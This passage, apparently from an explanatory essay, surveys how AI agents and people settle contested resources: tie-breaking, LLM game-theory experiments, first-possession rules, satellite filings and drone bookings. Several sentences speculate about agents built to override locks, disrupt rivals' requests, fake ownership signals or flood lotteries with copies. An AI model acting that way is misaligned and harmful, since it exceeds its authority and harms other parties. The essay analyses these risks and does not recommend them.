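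In a smaller trial, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the smallest identity number should switch while the others stayed put. TCAS units break ties similarly, by comparing transponder addresses. Parsaee and colleagues also gave o3's notes to copies of o3-mini, a cheaper model that had never escaped the loop by itself. With the notes, the copies escaped in two of three trials. Three trials are very few, but the result, like the others, suggests that models can follow a tie-breaking rule more easily than invent one.

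### Knowing that the other player is a copy

An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself might use that fact. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in August 2026 on games that each pair played once, without talking. The researchers told every player that its opponent ran the same model and that it should maximize its own reward. A pair scored 0 if it did as well as in the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike, 1 if it earned the highest possible combined payoff, and −1 if it earned the lowest.

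Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were recent commercial systems. The other 11 were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. The commercial models beat the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both chicken and anti-coordination, a game in which players gain by choosing different actions. Most of the small models scored near 0 in chicken, though scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.76. Several scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination because both copies of the model kept choosing the same action. Size made no clear difference among the small models.

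Anti-coordination is the more informative of the two games because it requires a tie-breaker, whereas a pair playing Chicken can have a high combined payoff when both players yield. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the small models' failures to the lack of any signal or player number that could break the tie. Yet two copies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities differ at most half the time, which is no better than in the mixed equilibrium. The commercial models probably used some difference between the copies, perhaps that one played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2.

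Because of the cost, the researchers didn't test the commercial models in larger teams. Most of the small models that did well in pairs did badly in larger teams, and scores fell further when each agent had three actions instead of two.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents might reason if they know only that they are similar. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes the other will make the same change with probability b. If b is 0, the agents end up in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, they use whichever strategy is best when both use it.

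Under this definition, each agent in the hawk-dove game with V = 50 and C = 100 fights with probability (1 − b)/(2(1 + b)). At b = 0, this probability is one half, as in the mixed equilibrium, and each agent's expected payoff is 12.5. At b = 1/2, each agent fights one time in six and has an expected payoff of 23.6. Exact copies (b = 1) never fight, and each has an expected payoff of 25, the same as with a shared coin.

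They do this well only because two doves can share the prize or settle peacefully who gets it. If the prize were wasted whenever both held back, the best common strategy for exact copies would be to go for it one time in three, which would bring each an average of 8.33. Tossing a coin for the prize would still bring each an average of 25. Similarity can therefore stop copies from fighting without settling which of them should have the prize.

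Models vary a lot in whether they reason this way. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score for how similar their opponent was to them, mainly in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Six models moved from always defecting at a score of 0 to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent, and it went back to defecting at higher scores. In chicken, the score affected behaviour mostly when it was low.

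Some models also responded to scores that were pure noise. An agent that yields because it was told that its opponent thinks the way it does is easy to exploit if the claim is false.

### When the agents want different things

Most of these tasks reward the group. A DivvyBench pair succeeds or fails together, and the agents in the ring try to reduce clashes everywhere. At the dining table, an agent that lets a neighbour go first can usually eat a moment later. The experiments therefore test whether agents can work out who should do what, but not whether an agent will give up something it values because a rule assigns it to the other side.

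The players' interests conflict in the games of Sinishaw and colleagues and of Kundu and colleagues, but neither group gave the players a signal for one of them to yield. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also covers chicken, including a version with a larger penalty for crashing, but again both players simply choose at the same time.

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, tested an arrangement closer to Aumann's mediator. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, played chicken. They sent each other sensible messages but struggled to get exactly one player to swerve, even after several rounds of talk. The researchers then added a third copy as an adviser that could see both players' information and insert statements into their instructions. After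 the researchers trained the adviser and the players, exactly one player swerved every time, which did not happen with an untrained adviser.

The adviser broke the tie, but the players had less reason to resist its advice than Aumann's players would. Their instructions were to reach an outcome in which only one swerved, and training rewarded them for doing so. A player that swerved was therefore following its instructions, even though the other got the higher payoff.

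In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) gave agents something like a shared random signal. The agents played snowdrift, a form of chicken in which each player gets 3 if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. In one version, a program outside the game gave the players random numbers before they chose. If both players had read an even first number to mean that the first player should yield, and an odd one to mean that the second should, the numbers would have worked like a fair coin toss. Each player would then have averaged 3, compared with 1.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

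The random numbers had no measurable effect when the agents played once. Nobody had told the agents what the numbers meant, so this result is little evidence of whether they would have obeyed a clear instruction. Numbers that the agents chose themselves did affect play, but the direction and size of the effect differed between models. The researchers also assigned the agents cooperative or selfish personalities.

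*CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for ways to sustain cooperation, includes another kind of mediator. Players can let it move for them, but it has to play the same action for everyone who delegates. In chicken, it could make both sides yield, but not have one yield while the other takes the prize.

Agents with opposed interests sometimes hold back when they can divide the resource. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity, with each share proportional to the bid. Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round bid as the Nash equilibrium predicts. Over ten rounds, with a prompt explaining that everyone gains if all bid less, they lowered their bids together and often cited fairness in their written reasoning. The prompt had suggested much of this, including how to signal cooperation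 and when to punish. Fairness also makes an even split the obvious answer when a resource can be divided evenly, but it gives no basis for choosing a winner when the resource can't be divided that way.

Reasoning about one another can also lead agents to rush for a resource. In another game run by Yuan and colleagues, five agents harvest from one renewable stock, and each is rewarded for its own catch. Agents that tried to predict the others concluded that the others would take a lot, so they took a lot first. The stock lasted for 32 per cent of the planned rounds on average, compared with 85 per cent when agents reasoned from role and scene.

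None of these experiments repeats Duffy and Feltovich's study with language models in place of students, so they don't show whether agents told to yield would respond to incentives or just follow the instruction. The latter is a serious possibility for models trained to follow instructions. It is also unclear how much a payoff stated in a prompt affects a model's choices, although Kundu and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning regularly cited their own payoff as a consideration.

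### Conventions in larger groups

Agents that meet repeatedly can build a convention from experience, as people do. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language-model agents met in pairs, and each chose a name from a list, with a reward if they matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings, yet populations settled on one name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference between them. A minority that always used a different name could overturn the convention once it was large enough.

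Buscemi and colleagues point out that the agents' task in that experiment was to converge. An agent lost nothing by giving up its favourite name, whereas the first players to defy a rule in a hawk-dove contest are worse off, as blues would be if they began to fight reds.

A convention that agents learn by watching one another also depends on accurate reports. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models on a repeated stag hunt, a game in which joining the hunt yields the most if enough others join, while staying out is safe. The agents spoke in turn, and a program reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them. The reversed choices counted as the real ones.

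In stag hunts where three of five agents had to join, the hunt succeeded in only 12 per cent of rounds when four agents' choices were reversed, although enough agents had originally chosen to join in 78 per cent. Most of the damage came directly from the reversals, since four are enough to ruin a hunt that all five agents wanted to join. The honest agents also joined less often as the number of false reports increased. Agents in a stag hunt have no reason to lie about joining, but an agent in a contest could gain by faking a signal that the prize is its own.

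### Agents from different developers

Copies of an agent start from the same assumptions, but agents from different companies may each arrive with a convention and assume the other shares it. Hayler and colleagues studied this in a game for two players, Alice and Bob, who get the same reward. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, or remove the wall, which lowers their reward by 5. Bob then guesses the animal, which adds 10 to their reward if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong. Either player can also drop out for a small reward.

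The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and either convention would earn the full 10. Without an agreed meaning, Bob's guess is worth nothing on average, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5.

Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning had an inherent advantage, then decided that a lit bulb usually stands for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said the natural convention was that a lit bulb means a dog. Both reasons were plausible, but the conventions conflicted, so the pair lost 10. Most pairs of different models scored well below the 5 they could have had for certain.

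Even alphabetical order didn't settle the matter. Some agents paired the animals and the light settings in what they took to be alphabetical order. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, and so matched "off" with the cat. The order of the animals also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Telling the models that they were playing a copy of themselves made matters worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but when told that its partner was a copy, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The model evidently acted as if a copy would share its sense of what was natural, but that sense was not stable.

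More capable models weren't reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning made some models more cautious and led others to assume a convention that didn't exist.

A game can also have two conflicting focal points. In another game, the players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the rest, at 1.01, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs. Either rule is reasonable, but two players fail to coordinate if each follows a different one.

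Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to put in every agent's instructions. Their first version tells an agent to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or on roles that could just as well be swapped. With this text, the models consistently removed the wall. It reduced failures in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when the models wrote a complete program in advance instead of choosing one move at a time.

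The text can also make agents too cautious. When the same pair played ten rounds, and could have learned what each signal meant, the agents kept paying for the safe option. The problem is more basic in a contest, where the parties often need an arbitrary role. Yuan and colleagues tried the same self-check on DivvyBench's contested items, and pairs using it succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for pairs that predicted each other.

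Developers could instead agree on a particular arbitrary rule, as the makers of TCAS units did with transponder addresses. That would be easy in the cat and dog game, where both players want the same outcome and need only agree on what the light means. When only one agent can have the prize, each developer would prefer the rule under which its own agents usually win, and might build agents that commit, before any signal appears, to holding firm.

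## First possession in orbit, in drone airspace and among AI agents

A first-possession rule gives a contested thing to whoever took or claimed it first. Lueck and Miceli, in *Property Law*, call first possession the dominant way of establishing ownership in both custom and law. It has determined who owns whales, minerals and river water. Developers of fast AI agents might favour such a rule, since it looks neutral and their agents would usually win.

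Unlike the owner-wins rule, first possession also determines how someone becomes the owner. It prevents fights if both sides can see who came first and if a fight would harm the latecomer more than the prize would benefit it.

It is usually easier to check who came first than who has the most need or merit. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that priority in time picks out a single owner except in rare ties. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, adds that finders who may keep what they find have a reason to bring it back into use. First possession also rewards people for discovering things that a government can't auction because nobody has identified them yet, such as sunken treasure or a future invention. People accept the rule readily. *Original Assignment of Private Property* gives parking spaces and restaurant seats as examples, and notes that many see the rule as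 egalitarian because everyone has the same chance at the start.

Haddock replies in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* that any rule with a single criterion results in one owner, including a rule that the strongest takes everything. He adds that first possession depends on force. Native Americans were the first possessors of the American interior, but the law that settlers enforced didn't recognise them as owners.

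### Racing to be first

Suppose two equally fast racers compete for a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, so each may spend up to 50 on getting there first. If both spend that much, they avoid a fight but still waste the prize's entire value.

Racers don't always waste the whole prize. If a racer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, each does best to spend 25 when the other spends 25, and together they waste half the prize.

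Haddock illustrates the problem with farmers, adapting a model by the economist Yoram Barzel. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the East. On an unclaimed plot in the West, their earnings would rise by 10 a year and reach 200 in a certain future year. The best time to move is that year, but somebody will move a year early to claim the plot first, somebody else will move two years early to get ahead of them, and so on. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the plot is settled ten years early, when it yields only 100, and the early losses cancel the entire later gain.

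Differences between the racers reduce this waste. Suppose one racer can claim the plot at a cost of 60 and the other at a cost of 100. The second racer will claim it as soon as it is worth 100, so the first claims it just before then and keeps about 40. Lueck and Miceli explain that if both know each other's costs, the racer with higher costs won't enter. But if rivals can copy the cheaper method, they become equal again and the waste returns. First possession therefore wastes least when everyone can predict the winner, which is also when the same party is likely to keep winning.

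A rush can also produce useful information. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* examines water rights in the western United States, where claimants at first knew equally little about the best places to divert a river. Their searches revealed information about the sites, and the study, unlike most of the literature, finds no basis for wasteful racing even during a rush.

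Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, distinguishes racing from a second kind of waste, overexploitation. If people can own fish or oil only by capturing it, they have reason to take too much too soon. A lot therefore depends on what counts as possession. Nineteenth-century Atlantic whalers typically had to have a harpoon fixed in a whale to own it. Lueck and Miceli report that for the more aggressive sperm whale, the first whaler to harpoon the animal owned it as long as the crew stayed in fresh pursuit.

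### Why permanent losers stop yielding

In the one-period hawk-dove game, an intruder yields because C exceeds V. Lasting ownership raises the stakes. Let d be the weight a party places on the next period relative to this one. If the winner of a single fight keeps the prize for good, winning is worth

V + dV + d²V + … = V/(1 − d).

A party that never owns anything gets 0 by always yielding. If it fights once, with an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is [V/(1 − d) − C]/2. Fighting is therefore better when V/(1 − d) exceeds C, or equivalently when d exceeds 1 − V/C. With V = 50 and C = 100, d must exceed 1/2.

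| Weight on the next period (d) | Value of lasting ownership | Average payoff from fighting once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −25 |
| 0.25 | 67 | −17 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 200 |

The calculation assumes that everyone will respect the new owner. If ousted owners fight back, ownership doesn't last and a fight is worth less. Outsiders are therefore tempted to break the convention of respecting owners because, if they win, everyone else will follow it.

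Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, made this argument about animals and added that respect for owners also lowers C. C, the cost of losing a fight, is the future that an animal risks by fighting. If only owners breed and vacancies almost never arise, an animal without a territory has hardly any future to lose, so it will risk death to attack even a stronger owner if it has some small chance of winning. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

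His argument applies only if territories last, breeding depends on having one, and vacancies are rare. The speckled wood's sunspots meet none of these conditions, since they soon disappear and new ones keep forming. In simulations by Kokko and colleagues, respect for owners often evolved, but floaters in those simulations could wait for an owner to die.

Grafen called an asymmetry divisive if respecting it creates individuals who, from some point in their lives, will always lose. Adult size is divisive because the smallest adult stays the smallest. Age isn't divisive if the older animal wins, because the young grow old and have a reason to survive until their turn comes. A rule favouring the young would fail because an old animal would never win again.

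A legal system can restore the reason to yield by adding a penalty for losing. At d = 0.8, a penalty that raised C from 100 to more than 250 would be enough, though penalties work less well on a party with nothing left to lose.

### Satellite filings

Two satellites that use the same frequencies in nearby orbits can disrupt each other's signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, decides partly by filing date whose network the other must accommodate. Its account of the rules, as they stood after a 2015 conference, describes three steps:

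1. A government announces a planned network, no more than seven years before it is due to start operating.
2. It sends the ITU full technical details and negotiates with governments whose networks might be affected. Those that filed earlier count even if they haven't launched anything. Later applicants must take the new network into account from the day the ITU receives its details.
3. It notifies the ITU of the frequencies for entry in an international register. Other governments must then consider them when assigning their own.

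An operator that files later has reason to follow the rules because interference can ruin its own signal too, and governments have bound themselves by treaty to apply them. A filing date, like an aircraft's transponder address, is easy to check and unrelated to who would win a fight. But an applicant can get an earlier date by hurrying, and filing costs far less than building a satellite, so applicants race to file before they have built one.

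The industry calls filings for satellites that may never fly "paper satellites". Via Satellite (2001) reported that the ITU was receiving about 42 coordination requests a month in mid-2000, or some 500 a year, compared with an estimated 75 satellites launched a year. Getting a network safely registered had taken 142 weeks, but the delay had since fallen to 96. An ITU document on the backlog lists excessive filing by governments among the causes, along with complex regulations and shortages of staff and resources.

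Deadlines now limit how long an applicant can hold a filing for a large constellation without launching it. Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, reports that an applicant must launch 10 per cent of its satellites within nine years, half within twelve and all within fourteen. China would therefore need 24,400 of its proposed 244,000 satellites in orbit by the ninth year. Estimates of the number of Chinese-made satellites now in orbit range from 1,300 to 1,900. Meanwhile, anyone else who wants the same orbits and frequencies has to queue behind China's filing, even if China has launched nothing under it.

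American companies have made very large requests too. In July 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, for permission to launch another 100,000 satellites (Jewett 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*). That month, Canales (2026), in *1.7 Million Satellites*, put the number of satellites planned worldwide at about 1.7 million, more than 100 for each of the roughly 14,500 in orbit.

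On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million orbiting data centres, satellites that carry computing equipment. SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The approval was conditional, and the FCC deferred part of the application (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute*, 2026). The FCC also restricted the frequencies and required safeguards against interference, but questions remain about protecting existing networks (CircleID, *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*).

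A US licence doesn't replace international coordination. The first deadline is so distant that it does little to discourage early claims. SpaceX may well intend to launch every satellite, but a company that didn't could have the same reason to file early.

The ITU also protects latecomers directly. In some frequency bands, it reserves a position in geostationary orbit for every country, along with the right to use certain frequencies there at any time. A satellite in this orbit stays above the same point on the equator. A country without a space industry therefore does not lose out permanently in those bands, though its position may stay empty for decades. The ITU says that efficiency and equity are not always compatible. The reserved positions do not give countries an equivalent share of the lower orbits that large satellite constellations use.

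Filing dates also settle contests only among those who want to use the frequencies, so astronomers can't protect a dark sky by filing first. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports concerns from the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society about collisions, the atmospheric effects of re-entering satellites and interference with astronomy. Canales cites a European Southern Observatory study that urges a cap of 100,000 satellites.

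### Drone flight plans

Drone operators can also reserve airspace by filing early. In a common form of traffic management, an operator submits a route and time, and a program checks them against the plans it has already accepted. If there is a conflict, the later applicant must change its plan. Under the European Union's rules for U-space, its designated drone airspace, special operations such as emergency flights have priority, and other requests are handled first come, first served.

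Giving priority to whoever files first favours operators who know their schedules in advance. Suppose a corridor can take one drone a minute. A company with regular deliveries books 45 of the 60 minutes in each hour a day ahead, and a courier carrying urgent medical samples learns of each job ten minutes beforehand. If the bookings fall at random, the courier finds its preferred minute taken three times in four and waits three minutes on average, while the delivery company never waits. The same rule applies to both, but even a well-run courier can't book a slot for a job it doesn't yet know about.

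If cancelling is free, the delivery company also has a reason to book minutes it may not need. A system could remove much of this advantage by treating all requests before a cut-off as simultaneous and drawing lots among those that conflict. The cut-off would have to be close enough to take-off for the courier to meet it, which would leave the delivery company less time to plan.

Serving requests in the order they arrive can also be inefficient. In the airport simulation by Im and colleagues, advice based on the airlines' costs led to a lower total cost than first come, first served. That total doesn't show who would gain or lose in drone airspace.

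### Claiming an AI that has no known owner

Fagan would apply first possession to AI systems themselves. He imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. It can keep running if the record of its owner disappears, but then nobody pays tax on its income or answers for the harm it does.

If a program's creator can be traced, Fagan would give the creator ownership. If the creator can't be traced, he would normally give the program to the firm that controls the server it sits on, but if it runs on a cloud service such as Amazon's, he would give it to the first party to decrypt it and take control. He argues that a cloud company has no more incentive than anyone else to improve such a program, and that control is easy to verify. Where capture would cost more than the program is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

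Fagan accepts that several parties may waste effort trying to capture the same program. His answer, which resembles Lueck and Miceli's, is that weaker competitors will stay out if they know who is ahead. Organisations with the most computing power and skill at decryption would then tend to win. The law would also have to allow some break-ins that it now treats as hacking, which could tempt people to attack a program and claim afterwards that it had seemed ownerless.

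People sometimes limit first possession when the stakes rise, as happened with internet domain names. Registrars originally assigned names first come, first served, and opportunists bought ones that matched well-known trademarks to resell them at a high price. American courts sided with the trademark owners, and Congress confirmed this in a 1999 law. Fagan notes a similar change in street parking, which is often open to anyone until spaces become scarce and the community reserves them for residents.

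### Agents that judge and race for ownership

AI agents would have to agree on who came first and what counts as possession for first possession to prevent conflict between them. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 24 language-model configurations with those of 108 people recruited in China. For each of 42 disputes, the models and people divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the disputed thing belonged to each.

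On average, the models' answers were about as similar to people's answers as people's were to one another's. But the models' answers were more alike and split ownership more evenly. In one dispute, somebody uncovers a piece of amber, a wave carries it away before they can pick it up, and another person later finds and takes it. People's answers centred on giving the later finder all 100 points. The models formed two groups, one centred on 40 points and the other on 70.

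An even split doesn't help much if only one agent can have the prize. If each agent acted on its own judgment, an agent from the first group might side with the discoverer and one from the second with the finder, so both could think they owned the amber. But the models were judging other people's disputes and had nothing to gain, so the test doesn't show how agents would act in their own contests.

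Speed matters even if agents agree on the rule, as it did for the Ralink network card with its short waiting times. A small advantage can have an even larger effect if the first agent to request a resource gets all of it. Suppose one agent makes its request after 200 milliseconds on average and another after 250. If each agent's time varies with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the faster agent wins 76 per cent of contests. If the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds, it wins more than 99.9 per cent.

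None of this evidence comes from AI agents competing for lasting ownership, so what follows about future agents is inference. Copies of one model would be nearly evenly matched in a race to claim something, so they might waste much of its value by checking for it constantly or claiming it long before they need it. Agents from different developers might waste less, but the same developer's agents could win almost every time. If agents gave up nothing by making a claim, that would also encourage them to claim things they had no plan to use, like the orbital filings made for satellites that exist only on paper.

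Whether the losers would keep yielding depends on whether future contests matter to the agents or to their developers. An agent that exists only for one short task may place no weight on the next contest, but a developer whose agents lose every day will. That developer could have a reason to build agents that override locks or disrupt a rival's requests, even if no single contest would justify the risk.

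### Expiry, rotation, auctions and lotteries

Some rules that limit early advantage still leave a motive to fight. In the following table, V = 50, C = 100 and d = 0.8, so a party without the prize has reason to fight if winning would bring it more than 100.

| Rule | Who may stay locked out | Value of winning one fight |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent first possession | Latecomers | 250 |
| Use it or lose it | Latecomers, while the holder uses the prize | 250 |
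| Expiry after two periods, then a new draw | Nobody | 90 |
| Rotation, or a new lottery each period | Nobody | 50 |
| One lottery for permanent ownership | Losers of the draw | 250 |
| Auction of permanent ownership | Parties that can't pay | 250 |

With expiry, a fight wins only the rest of the current term. The outsider yields when two periods remain, which are worth 50 + 40 = 90, but fights when three remain, which are worth 122. A short term therefore prevents a fight in this example, but Lueck and Miceli show that owners invest less when they may lose what the investment produces. Even where first possession is the right rule, as it may be for inventions, Haddock thinks it should usually be limited in time, as patents are.

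Use-it-or-lose-it rules, which apply to minerals, water and trademarks, free up things that nobody is using. They would discourage paper satellites and unused drone bookings, but a holder that keeps using a valuable prize can keep it forever. The rules reduce the motive to fight only if they create enough vacancies to give outsiders a realistic chance of ownership.

Rotation and repeated lotteries give every party a future worth protecting, much as Grafen's rule based on age does. They work only if the prize is easy to transfer and a fight wins no more than the current turn. A radio channel or computing time is more likely to meet these conditions than a satellite network that takes years to build. A single lottery for permanent ownership gives everyone an equal chance and removes the reason to race, but afterwards its losers are in the same position as any other permanent loser.

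An auction replaces spending on a race with a payment that somebody else can use. Running one still costs money because the state must first establish and police the rights it sells, and Lueck and Miceli cite Epstein's warning that interest groups will try to bend the rules. Selling permanent ownership also gives the losing bidder no reason to respect it, but sharing the proceeds could. Suppose the winner instead pays the loser 25 each period for as long as the loser leaves the prize alone. At d = 0.8, the loser does better by keeping the peace, because the payments are worth 125 to it and it would expect only 75 from a fight.

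Among AI agents, a lottery or rota would also have to limit how many places one developer could take. Otherwise, a developer could enter a thousand copies of its agent and win most of the draws. Allocating turns to developers or users instead of individual agents would prevent this, provided the organiser could tell who controlled each agent.
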